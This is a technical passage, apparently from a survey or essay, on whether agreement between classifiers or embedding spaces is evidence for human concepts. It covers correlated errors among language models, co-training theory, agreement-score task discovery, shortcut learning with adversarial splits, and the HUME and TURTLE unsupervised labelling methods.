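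Testing independence therefore takes some labelled items, and raw agreement is a poor measure even then. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two classifiers with independent errors and 95% accuracy agree on whether an item is easy or hard, in the sense of both being right or both wrong, 90.5% of the time. The usual correction subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible excess:

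κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If κ is zero, the errors fall on items independently. A positive κ means that the classifiers tend to fail on the same items.

In *Sensory Modality Segregation*, de Sa tested what happens when independence fails, using sound and lip-movement recordings of a speaker repeating five syllables. De Sa split each kind of recording into two parts. The algorithm did best when one network received all the sound and the other received all the lip movement. Moving part of the sound to the lip-movement network usually hurt performance, so much that discarding that part gave better results. The part was useful, since a supervised network did much better with it than without it. But the two parts of the sound varied together even among repetitions of one syllable, so the networks could agree by following those variations instead of the syllable.

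Image models tend to make less correlated errors when they are trained differently. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and counted the photographs that only one model in a pair classified correctly. This number was lowest for pairs that differed only in their random starting point, and it rose for pairs that differed in training settings, architecture, objective and training data, in that order. Combining a standard model with 76.5% accuracy and a model trained on captioned web images with 75.5% accuracy gave 83.4%. In a similar comparison, CLIP did better on human-made objects and the standard model did better on nature. These results favour pairing models with different training, although their errors can still be far from independent.

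Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested how shared training data affects the similarity of embeddings. They trained pairs of small image and text models on datasets with a chosen proportion of items in common, and found that more overlap generally made the embeddings more alike. They also trained pairs on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, such as shape for one model and digit for the other. The embeddings grew more alike as the labels covered more of the same attributes. Overlap in both data and labels had the strongest effect. These models are much smaller than CLIP or DINOv2, but the results give a causal reason to doubt that models trained on similar collections of web pictures are independent.

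The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. They concern answers to questions rather than groupings of embeddings, so they are only indirect evidence about premise 2. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate pairs of models shared mistakes more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

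More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models hardly changed when the researchers corrected for how difficult smaller models found each item.

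An error correlation of 0.56 would badly distort an error-rate estimate that assumed independence. If two classifiers each had a 10% error rate and their errors had this correlation, they would disagree on 7.9% of items, compared with 18% if their errors were independent. An estimate that assumed equal error rates and independent errors would then put each classifier's error rate at about 4%. Correlated errors could also make a grouping that both models share but no person uses look well supported.

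Agreement can still be useful when errors are related. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several language models solve the same problems and picked the most common answer. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, voting across models chose the right answer from a fixed pool 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for voting among one model's repeated answers. Different models' wrong answers tended to differ, so a wrong answer rarely got more votes than the right one. But all the models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of a broader multiple-choice set, and no method that relies on agreement can detect such errors.

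The contrast depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, but a two-way grouping has only one for each item, so two classifiers that are both wrong about an item must agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case closer to the two-way grouping. On its multiple-choice questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

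Hossain and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence by their measure, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. This suggests that, in a search through embedding spaces, a somewhat weaker model with different training could be a better check than a second leading model. However, the weaker model may also fail to support more of the categories people use.

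### Penalising disagreement and exchanging labels

In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) distinguish methods that aim to reduce disagreement between two classifiers from methods that learn from it.

Co-regularisation trains two classifiers together to minimise their errors on a few labelled items plus a penalty for each unlabelled item on which their outputs differ. A common penalty is the squared difference, ‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖², where f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) are the two classifiers' outputs for the same item. The unlabelled items never receive labels, but the penalty rules out many pairs of classifiers that would fit the labelled items equally well.

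In co-training, each classifier learns from the labelled items, then labels some unlabelled items for the other to train on, and the process repeats. This works only while the classifiers disagree, since a classifier learns nothing from a label it would have predicted itself. Wang and Zhou prove that the classifiers can improve if their disagreement is large enough compared with their error rates. They also prove that the disagreement and error rates eventually settle, which explains why further rounds stop helping. With too many starting labels, the classifiers have little left to learn from each other, and with too few, they pass on too many mistakes.

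De Sa's algorithm combines the two approaches, because the networks exchange labels to reduce disagreement. With no labelled items to constrain them, the networks can agree by putting everything in one class. In the later work on syllables, de Sa rescaled the links to the classes at every step to discourage this. Methods that search several embedding spaces for a common labelling, such as Gadetsky and Brbić's, face the same problem.

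Co-training can also succeed without independence. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaces it with a weaker condition called expansion. When the classifiers are already confident about some of the items in a class, there must always be enough other items about which only one classifier is confident, so that its labels can train the other. In one example from the paper, the items form clusters in each view. Under independence, an item from one bird cluster in the first view could fall in any bird cluster in the second. Expansion can hold even if each cluster in the first view shares items with only three in the second, provided that these overlaps connect the whole class well. A label can then spread from cluster to cluster.

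Their proof assumes that a classifier is never both confident and wrong. They also examined, less formally, what happens if the views contradict each other on a small share of items. In that case, correct labels spread quickly at first, while wrong ones build up slowly. Once the classifiers have labelled most of the class, few correct labels are left to add and wrong ones accumulate fast, so it is better to stop early. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends Blum and Mitchell's result to views that depend on each other, to explain how a model can outperform the weaker model that supplied its training labels.

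### Items on which the views really differ

Two classifiers can disagree even when each is right about the input it received. A person may say "yes" without nodding, or a news video may show one event while the text beside it describes another. Christoudias, Urtasun and Darrell (2008) call this view disagreement in *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement*. Forcing the classifiers to agree on such items teaches at least one of them something false.

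They propose removing these items before training. Their method treats an uninformative signal, such as silence or a still head, as a background class that can occur with any real class. A nod usually comes with a "yes" or with silence, so it leaves little uncertainty about the sound. Silence can come with a nod, a shake or no movement, so it leaves more uncertainty about the head. For each item, the method estimates how uncertain each view is given the other. If the uncertainty is below average in one direction and above average in the other, one view is probably informative and the other is background, so the method does not count the item as an agreement.

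Christoudias and colleagues tried this on artificial data with two real classes and a background class. Ordinary co-training started to fail when the views differed on more than 40% of the items. With the filter, the classifiers stayed accurate when the views differed on up to 90%. The data matched the method's assumptions, in particular that two different real classes never occur together.

Two models that embed the same photograph can break that assumption. If the photograph shows a cat watching a bird, one model may place it among the cats and the other among the birds, and neither embedding represents background. A filter designed for silence and still heads isn't designed to catch this kind of disagreement, where the models group the photograph by different parts of the picture. Removing every photograph on which the models disagree would also be risky, because they would then agree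 on the rest by construction, and their agreement would no longer be evidence for the grouping.

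## Labellings that two separately trained networks learn alike

Co-training and de Sa's algorithm need two sources of information about each item, but agreement can also serve as a test when there is only one source. We can label a set of pictures in some way, train two networks on those labels from different random starting points, and check whether they label new pictures the same way. If they do, the labels contain a pattern that this kind of network picks up reliably.

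Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, used this test to search for labellings, which they call tasks. They kept the network fixed, whereas machine learning researchers usually start with a labelling and look for a network that learns it well.

### The agreement score

A large network can memorise any labels, even random ones. After training on random labels it still gives an answer for every new picture, but a second network with the same training gives different answers, because the labels contain no pattern to settle them. The agreement score measures this:

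AS(τ) = E[ f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂) ]

Here τ is a labelling that gives each training picture a 0 or a 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the parameters of two networks trained separately on it. A network with parameters w gives the answer f(x; w) for a new picture x. The bracket equals 1 if the two networks' answers match and 0 if they don't, and E averages this over new pictures and random training runs. Two networks that guessed at random would score 0.5.

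Computing the score doesn't require labels for the new pictures. This is convenient for a search, but it also means that the score does not measure accuracy. Two networks that are usually right can agree as often as two that are usually wrong, as with the classifiers that had error rates of 10% and 90%.

Atanov and colleagues prove two general inequalities:

best-case accuracy ≥ AS(τ) ≥ 2 × (actual accuracy) − 1

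Best-case accuracy is the accuracy the networks would have if the correct label for each new picture were the one most of them give. The second inequality holds because two networks can disagree about a picture only if at least one of them is wrong. Two networks with 90% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 80% of the pictures. High agreement, however, guarantees only that the networks would look accurate under some labelling of the new pictures, which may not be the correct one.

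The researchers tested the score on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for measuring agreement. They made human labellings by giving five of the ten classes the label 1 and the other five the label 0, and picked 20 of the 252 ways to do this at random. They also made 20 labellings by giving every photograph a random label. They trained the main network, an 18-layer convolutional network called ResNet-18, long enough to fit every labelling perfectly, including the random ones.

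The human labellings scored far higher than the random ones, which stayed close to 0.5. The gap also appeared with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a set of small patches. Human labellings scored lower with these networks than with ResNet-18. There was still a gap when the two networks differed only in the order of their training pictures, or only through tiny random variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

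The score is less useful with few training pictures, because human labellings score lower and random ones score higher. Random labellings may score higher because the two networks barely move from their starting points and so remain similar.

Since the random labellings are a fair sample of all possible labellings, high scores must be rare. But 45,000 pictures have 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so even a tiny fraction of them is an enormous number.

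### Searching for high-scoring labellings

Labels that are only 0 or 1 cannot change gradually, so they are hard to improve in small steps. Atanov and colleagues therefore produced the labels with another network, the task network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each picture. A small change in its parameters changes these numbers slightly. The search has an inner level, which trains two networks on the current labels, and an outer level, which adjusts the labels so that two new networks trained on them would agree more.

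A search that only maximised agreement could give every picture the same label, the trap that de Sa's networks also had to avoid. Even without that problem, the search returns a single labelling, and repeating it from other starting points tended to produce similar or identical ones. The researchers therefore looked for a whole set of labellings at once and maximised

(average agreement score) − λL

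where L is a penalty that grows when the labellings are alike, and λ sets its weight. They define the similarity of two labellings as the share of pictures that have the same label in both or the share that have opposite labels, whichever is larger. Swapping the names of the classes therefore makes no difference, and the lowest possible similarity is 0.5. The splits of the twelve pictures by animal and by background have exactly this value.

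Training a separate task network for each labelling would take a lot of memory and computation, so all the labellings share one encoder. It maps each picture to 32 numbers, and any flat boundary through the origin of this space defines a labelling, with 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The penalty depends only on the encoder:

L = log E[ exp(α cos(e(x), e(x′))) ]

Here e(x) and e(x′) are the embeddings of two random pictures, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and α is a positive constant. L is low when the embeddings point evenly in all directions. Every boundary through the origin then has about half of the pictures on each side, which rules out the labelling that puts everything in one class. Two boundaries at right angles cut the pictures into four equal parts, so their labellings differ on half of the pictures.

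Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Choose one of 32 fixed boundaries, all at right angles to each other, and use it with the encoder to label the training pictures.
2. Start two networks with random parameters and train both on these labels for 50 steps.
3. At each step, before the networks train on the next batch of pictures, compare their outputs for that batch.
4. Work backwards through the training steps to calculate how each of the encoder's parameters affected the agreement. Change the parameters to raise the agreement and lower L, then return to step 1.

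Agreement measured after fifty training steps, far fewer than in full training, had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full score. A search took about 24 hours.

### What the search found

The 32 labellings from CIFAR-10 had an average similarity of 0.51, so they were almost as different from each other as possible. Their agreement scores were about as high as those of the human labellings. The categories people used for CIFAR-10 are therefore only a few of the many labellings a ResNet-18 learns reliably.

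Many of the discovered labellings seem to follow colour. In one, the first class contains pictures with a lot of blue, from sky or water, and the second contains orange ones. Another seems to depend on the background. People can make sense of these groupings, though the groupings have little to do with the ten classes. But the researchers identified the patterns by looking at the photographs that the network classified most confidently, and a pattern may be much less clear in the rest of the dataset.

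The patterns were easiest to see when the encoder used only eight numbers per picture, and became harder to recognise with 32 or 128. On the project's website, EPFL's *Task Discovery* (2022), visitors can guess the labels of further photographs. The researchers expect people to find some of these labellings very hard, including ones with agreement scores of around 0.88.

On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, every discovered labelling scored above 0.8, while the human labellings scored below 0.65. The researchers suspect that this is because the dataset has many similar classes, and a human labelling can put two of them on opposite sides. A method that kept only the labellings with the highest scores would have rejected all the human ones.

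Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much they agreed on other images, including flowers, pets, textures and pure noise. For ResNet-18 and the MLP, the discovered labellings kept nearly the same agreement scores across these images, while the scores of human labellings varied more. This makes sense, because a rule about colour applies to any picture, whereas it is unclear whether a texture should count as an animal or a vehicle.

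Labellings with high scores can also be found without the search. Atanov and colleagues took an untrained ResNet-18 with random parameters, sorted the photographs by its output, and labelled the top half 1 and the bottom half 0. Networks trained on such labels had an agreement score of about 0.85, similar to the score for human labellings. However, different untrained networks gave rather similar labellings, with an average similarity of 0.68, so drawing networks at random is an inefficient way to find a varied set. Atanov and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how the random parameters are chosen.

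Later research suggests why this happens. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute, for example by how quickly the output varies as the input changes. Nearly all small networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, computed simple functions. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, had the same effect. ResNet-18 has both. If untrained ResNet-18s compute simple functions and training also tends to produce simple functions, two networks trained on an untrained one's labels will probably label new inputs in the same way. Networks with some other activation functions, such as tanh, computed complex functions when they were deep or had large parameters, so the tendency does not apply to neural networks in general.

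Simplicity may also explain why human labellings score well, though many simple labellings mean nothing to people. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers turned tables of data into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels. The network did well on new rows, although its design suits photographs, not tables. The paper attributes almost all of this success to the network's tendency to learn simple rules, which the labels people use in practice also tend to follow.

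### The green pixel labelling

Atanov and colleagues constructed an example of such a rule. They chose one pixel position and labelled each photograph 1 if the green value of that pixel was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold so that half the photographs fell in each class.

This labelling had an agreement score of about 0.98, and a network trained on it had a test accuracy of 0.96. The network had learned the rule, since its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced every pixel except the chosen one with random noise, and fell to 0.5 when they randomised only the chosen pixel.

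A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels, and the label depends on only one of them. A person looking at examples from both classes would see a random mixture of animals and vehicles. The researchers did not test this on people, but a different result seems very unlikely.

The green pixel labelling shows that two networks can agree on a labelling that has no human meaning. The labelling follows a real pattern that extends to new pictures, and the two networks learn it independently, but people can't see it. Better training or a larger sample would not change this, because the networks have learned the pattern correctly.

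Two networks that receive the same pictures can also make many of the same errors. If both were 96% accurate and made independent errors, they would agree on about 92% of the photographs. Agreement on 98% means that about three quarters of each network's errors were also the other's, probably on photographs where the pixel was close to the threshold. The co-training bound would not apply to these networks, since it requires two views that are independent given the class.

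Embeddings from large models can also encode changes to an image that people may not notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image models, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They compressed, sharpened or resized photographs, often too slightly for people to notice, and trained linear classifiers to predict from the embeddings how each photograph had been processed. For the best models trained on captioned images, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate on each task, choosing among six levels of compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing.

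These traces affect which pictures a model places close together. In one version of CLIP, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 54% in a version of DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both types of camera and used the embeddings to find each photograph's match. Some models found nearly every match when the other photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but could find fewer than 85% when the others came from the same type as the query.

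A labelling by compression level would therefore be close to linearly separable in several embedding spaces, even though people couldn't see the compression. A second model helps rule out such a labelling only if its embeddings lack the trace. Models trained on captions kept the strongest traces, and models trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues think this is because the image-only models learn from heavily altered copies of pictures. When the researchers added such alterations to the training of a caption-based model, its traces became weaker. This is a further reason to pair CLIP with DINOv2 instead of another model trained on captions.

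### Agreement scores from different architectures

Comparing different kinds of network might also filter out labellings that only one kind learns reliably. Atanov and colleagues ran the search separately with ResNet-18, the MLP and the ViT, finding 32 labellings with each. They then scored every labelling with all three architectures.

The scores from ResNet-18 and the MLP correlated at 0.8 on the human labellings alone, so the two kinds of network seemed to learn the same labellings well. When the researchers included the labellings discovered with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17. Many of the discovered labellings had high scores with ResNet-18 but not with the other networks. The scores from the MLP and the ViT agreed much better.

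Human labellings are an unreliable basis for judging whether two models have the same tendencies, because they are a small and unusual sample of what the models can learn. The low correlation is encouraging for methods that compare models, since comparing with a second architecture can rule out labellings that the first supports. This comparison might not rule out the green pixel, though, because an MLP has separate weights for every pixel and could easily learn that rule.

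The differences may not come from architecture alone. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports experiments on 430 models of four common kinds, with starting parameters learned from related problems instead of drawn at random. A single architecture could have very different tendencies depending on its starting parameters. The weak transfer between ResNet-18 and the MLP therefore applies to networks with standard random starting points. Two models with the same architecture but different earlier training could differ just as much.

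### Starting from self-supervised embeddings

Atanov and colleagues conclude that a search needs extra constraints to find labellings that people would recognise. They tested one by giving the encoder SimCLR embeddings instead of photographs. SimCLR trains a model without labels to ignore certain alterations of a picture, including changes of colour. The two networks in the inner level still learned from the original photographs.

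The discovered labellings then looked less like colour patterns and more like categories. One class, for example, contained vehicles against different backgrounds. To measure the change, the researchers trained a linear classifier in the encoder's space on each human labelling and recorded how closely the classifier could match it. The similarity was fairly low for most human labellings without SimCLR and notably higher with it.

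Part of this improvement comes from human knowledge, because the search relies on someone's decision that a change of colour should not affect what a picture shows. Atanov and colleagues point out that the right alterations depend on what we want to find. If we wanted to know the direction from which an object was photographed, training on rotated copies would remove the information we needed.

Gadetsky and Brbić's later search uses embeddings from pretrained models throughout. Gadetsky and colleagues show that their own version favours labellings that separate the classes by a wide margin.

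### Adversarial splits

The discovered labellings also show what a network learns when two rules fit its training data equally well. Suppose we use the twelve pictures to train a network to tell birds from cats. We train it on the birds with blue backgrounds and the cats with green backgrounds, and keep the birds with green backgrounds and the cats with blue backgrounds for testing. The background gives the right answer for every training picture, but a network that learns the background instead of the animal will get every test picture wrong.

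Atanov and colleagues build what they call an adversarial split from a human labelling and a discovered labelling with a high agreement score. They train a network on the pictures for which the two labellings match and test it on those for which they differ. This changes only which pictures are used for training and testing, not the pictures or their labels. When the human labelling has ten classes, they divide the classes into two groups and choose pictures so that the discovered labelling matches the group in the training set and contradicts it in the test set. They used untrained networks to supply the second labelling for ImageNet and for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs in which the network had to recognise blond hair.

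| Labels to predict | Second labelling | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups of classes | Discovered | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Discovered | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Untrained network | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In the first row, an accuracy of 0.17 means that the network followed the discovered labelling on 83% of the test pictures, since the two labellings give opposite answers for every one. The network had learned a different rule, often called a shortcut, that also fit the training pictures.

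The agreement scores largely predict which labelling a network learns. The researchers made adversarial splits from all pairs among ten discovered and four human labellings. If one labelling had a clearly higher agreement score, the network followed that one. If the scores were similar, the network followed neither, and its accuracy was close to 0.5. Two networks trained on such a split still agreed with each other in most cases, so they had learned a third rule in common.

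As the third rule illustrates, high agreement between two networks doesn't show that they learned the labelling we gave them, so agreement alone can't confirm a candidate concept. We also have to compare their answers with the labelling on items where another rule would give a different answer.

Atanov and colleagues left the theoretical explanation open, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) offers a partial one. The paper uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which records how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output for another. The kernel splits the network's answers into patterns, and in the simplest case the remaining error on each pattern shrinks with training time t in proportion to e^(−ηst), where η is the learning rate and s is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has twice the eigenvalue of another, its error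 has fallen to 1% when the other's is at 10%.

For linear networks and clustered data, Lim and colleagues prove that patterns tied to larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues. In Waterbirds, a common test set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The pictures cluster by background, so the network learns the background first. Patterns tied to larger clusters also keep more influence on the final answers when the pictures within a cluster vary, so longer training does not remove the shortcut. In experiments with ResNet-18, shortcuts predicted the true labels less well than the intended features did but were more "available", meaning closer to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

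The adversarial splits are a purer case because both rules fit every training picture and neither predicts better, so the rules differ only in how easily the network learns them. The agreement score seems to capture this difference.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a detector that extracts shortcuts from a trained model's embeddings. The shortcuts it found in Waterbirds and CelebA matched known biases. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that replacing the usual activation function with one learned for the dataset led networks to more complex solutions and improved results on datasets with shortcuts. Changing the activation function would probably also change which labellings have high agreement scores, so a labelling's score depends on the kind of network.

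## Labellings that are separable in several embedding spaces

Atanov and colleagues had to train two networks from scratch for each labelling they tried, and many of the labellings they found followed colour. Gadetsky and Brbić's method, HUME, instead keeps two pretrained image models frozen and searches for a labelling that linear classifiers can learn from each model's embeddings.

### How HUME searches

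Gadetsky and Brbić call an embedding space sufficiently strong for a labelling if a linear classifier, trained on part of the dataset with those labels, makes few errors on the rest. A labelling is invariant to a pair of spaces if both are sufficiently strong for it. The definition sets no threshold for "few errors", so in practice the method searches for the labelling with the lowest error.

We could add up the held-out errors in the two spaces and minimise the total over all labellings. But CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings with ten classes. HUME narrows the search by building every labelling from the first space:

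τ(x) = A(W φ₁(x))

Here φ₁(x) is the embedding of picture x in the first space, scaled to length 1. W contains one direction for each class, all at right angles to each other. Multiplying W by the embedding gives the cosine of the angle between the embedding and each class's direction. The sparsemax function A turns these cosines into class probabilities, most of them zero, so a picture goes mainly to the class with the closest direction. Any labelling of this form is close to linearly separable in the first space, so HUME only has to test it in the second.

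The search works like this:

1. Choose random directions W.
2. Draw 10,000 pictures and label them with the current W.
3. Train a linear classifier on 9,000 of these pictures, using their embeddings in the second space, for 300 steps.
4. Measure the classifier's error on the other 1,000.
5. Work backwards through the 300 steps to calculate how changing W would have affected that error. Change W to lower the error and return to step 2.

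HUME repeats this for 1,000 rounds and averages each round's error over 20 random draws to make the updates steadier.

Suppose we run HUME on the twelve bird and cat pictures with two classes, using model A as the first space and model B as the second. The boundary between the classes must pass through zero, and any such line in model A splits the pictures either by animal or by background. Of these two splits, a linear classifier in model B can learn only the split by animal, so HUME returns that split. But HUME could return the green pixel labelling if both models' embeddings recorded the value of that pixel.

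A search for low error can always succeed by putting every picture in one class. HUME blocks this by subtracting ηR from the error, where

R = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

is the entropy of the class sizes, pₖ is the share of pictures in class k, and η is a weight that Gadetsky and Brbić set to 10. R is zero when one class contains everything and highest when all classes are the same size. When they set η to zero on CIFAR-10, the search did collapse into one class. Values from 1 to 10 all worked. The term favours classes of equal size, which suits CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are exactly equal.

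### How closely HUME matched the human labels

Gadetsky and Brbić made the first space by training a network on each dataset's own photographs with MoCo, which uses no labels. They took the second from CLIP, DINOv2 or BiT, the last of which was trained on a large labelled collection. They ran the search on CIFAR-10 from 100 random starting points and compared each labelling's held-out accuracy with its clustering accuracy, measured against the human labels. The correlation was 0.93, and the labellings with the highest held-out accuracy were nearly identical to the human one.

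The correlation was 0.90 on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, but only 0.47 on CIFAR-100-20, which sorts a hundred classes into twenty broad groups. Gadetsky and Brbić attribute the lower correlation to weak embeddings, since even a linear classifier trained with the human labels reached only 72.5% accuracy in the MoCo space. All the labellings in each comparison came from the same kind of search, so the correlation doesn't show how well held-out accuracy would rank other kinds, such as the colour patterns that Atanov and colleagues found.

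Runs from different starting points give different labellings, so HUME combines all 100. It matches the classes of each labelling to those of the labelling with the highest held-out accuracy, then gives each picture the class it has in most of the labellings. A vote among the best five was already stable. The table shows the results with DINOv2 as the second space.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100-20 |
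|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on both embeddings joined | 77.1% | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| SPICE, an earlier clustering method | 86.2% | 84.5% | 46.8% |
| HUME | 90.8% | 88.4% | 55.5% |
| Linear classifier with human labels, MoCo embeddings | 88.9% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

HUME also used DINOv2 and the labelled classifier did not, which makes HUME's lead on STL-10 less surprising. The comparison with k-means is fairer because both methods used the same two embeddings. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, HUME reached 51.1%, compared with 41.1% for the best earlier method that used a network of the same size.

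### Why the search favours wide margins

Gadetsky and colleagues later worked out which labellings this kind of search prefers. They assumed two classes, +1 and −1, and a labelling that is linear in the same space as the classifier, so the classifier can always separate the classes. They measured the classifier's loss on the pictures it was trained on. The loss for each picture is exp(−τ(x) w·φ(x)), where w is the classifier's weights. The loss shrinks as the picture moves further onto the correct side of the boundary.

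Their argument uses a result that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. When two classes are separable, the classifier can always lower its loss by increasing its weights, so the weights keep growing throughout training. Their direction, however, settles on the boundary with the widest margin. After M training steps, the weights are approximately

w ≈ w* log M + c

Here c is a constant vector and w* describes the widest-margin boundary, scaled so that the nearest pictures score exactly +1 or −1. With this scaling, the margin is 1/‖w*‖. The rest of the argument has three steps:

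1. The nearest pictures have scores of about log M on the correct side, so the loss of each one shrinks in proportion to 1/M.
2. The losses of the nearest pictures add up to an amount proportional to ‖w*‖²/M.
3. Every other picture has a positive loss, so the total loss must be at least that large.

In full, the bound is

total loss ≥ ‖w*‖² / (M s eʳ)

where s is the size of each training step and r is an error term that shrinks to zero as M grows. A labelling can therefore have a low loss only if ‖w*‖ is small, which means that the margin is wide.

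For the twelve pictures in model A, ‖w*‖² is 1 for the split by animal and 1/9 for the split by background. A search that used only model A would choose the background split because it has the wider margin. This result gives no reason to expect that people use the labelling with the widest margin.

Gadetsky and colleagues call the result rather informal, because the formula for w holds only after many steps and they did not analyse the error term closely. HUME also differs from the simplified version in using a different loss, allowing many classes and scoring the classifier on held-out pictures. They argue that the conclusion also applies to HUME because a wide margin limits the error on unseen data. Searching for the labelling with the widest margin goes back to at least 2004, but the early methods were too slow for large datasets.

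### TURTLE and its shortcut

Gadetsky and colleagues then built TURTLE, a method that looks for wide margins in several spaces at once. It trains one linear classifier in each space on the same labelling and minimises the sum of their losses:

L = Σₖ Σₓ ℓ(wₖ · φₖ(x), τ(x))

Here k indexes the spaces, x indexes the pictures, and ℓ is the loss of one classifier on one picture. TURTLE builds τ by making one linear labelling in each space and averaging their class probabilities, whereas HUME can use only labellings from its first space. TURTLE also applies an entropy term to each space's labelling.

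If the labelling of the twelve pictures follows the background, model B's classifier can do no better than give each picture even odds, at a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The summed loss is therefore normally lower when the labelling follows the animal. But the penalty is finite, because a classifier that ignores the pictures and gives equal odds to C classes has a loss of log C. A labelling with very strong support in one space could still beat one with moderate support in both.

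The slowest part of HUME is working backwards through the classifier's training. Changing the labelling affects the loss directly, and also indirectly by changing the weights the classifier learns. TURTLE trains and scores its classifiers on the same pictures. Once a classifier has nearly finished training, small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss on those pictures, so TURTLE can ignore the indirect effect. HUME can't ignore it, because it scores its classifier on held-out pictures, where the classifier has not minimised the loss.

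In each of 6,000 rounds, TURTLE trains each classifier for ten steps with the labelling fixed, then changes the labelling once with the classifiers fixed. On ImageNet, this took 4.8 minutes, compared with three to five hours for HUME. Across five datasets, TURTLE was 7 to 75 times faster than HUME, partly because it used ten classifier steps per round while HUME used 300.

Without held-out pictures, the search could favour a labelling that the classifiers have only memorised. To check for this, TURTLE runs the search with 50 combinations of settings and then treats each resulting labelling as if it were correct. For each one, it trains linear classifiers on nine tenths of the pictures, tests them on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has served as the test set. It selects the labelling with the highest average score, without using any human labels.

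On 26 datasets, this score had an average correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on the human labels, much weaker than the 0.93 on CIFAR-10. It is still useful: choosing a labelling by this score gave the best one, or one within 1.5 percentage points of the best, on 20 of the 26 datasets.

### Results on 26 datasets

The table compares three methods that used the same embeddings, from DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-L/14. HUME has two columns because it can build its labelling from either model and test it in the other.

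| Dataset | k-means | HUME, labelling from CLIP | HUME, labelling from DINOv2 | TURTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68.9% | 75.3% | 69.7% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 71.2% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Food101 | 78.0% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 54.0% | 45.8% | 57.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 72.4% |

TURTLE had the highest accuracy on all five, so accuracy depends on how a method uses the embeddings as well as on the embeddings themselves. The ImageNet figure is an average of three runs. Gadetsky and colleagues' headline figure is 72.9%, 5.5 percentage points above the best earlier unsupervised result.

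CLIP's zero-shot classifier needs a description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch". CLIP embeds the descriptions and gives each picture the class whose description is closest to it. TURTLE beat this classifier on 15 of the 26 datasets and by an average of 4 percentage points. The largest gains were 35 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, 21 on MNIST and 20 on Flowers102. Web captions probably rarely describe land use in satellite images, so class names may help CLIP less on EuroSAT. The zero-shot classifier did better on ImageNet, with 75.5%.

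In a test with a smaller CLIP model and DINOv2, TURTLE labelled only 32.6% of the pictures in Stanford Cars correctly. The dataset has 196 classes defined by make and model. Three methods that started from the class names and then adjusted to the unlabelled pictures reached between 57.4% and 62.1%. The poor result on cars was an exception, as TURTLE beat all three methods on nine of the eleven datasets in the test.

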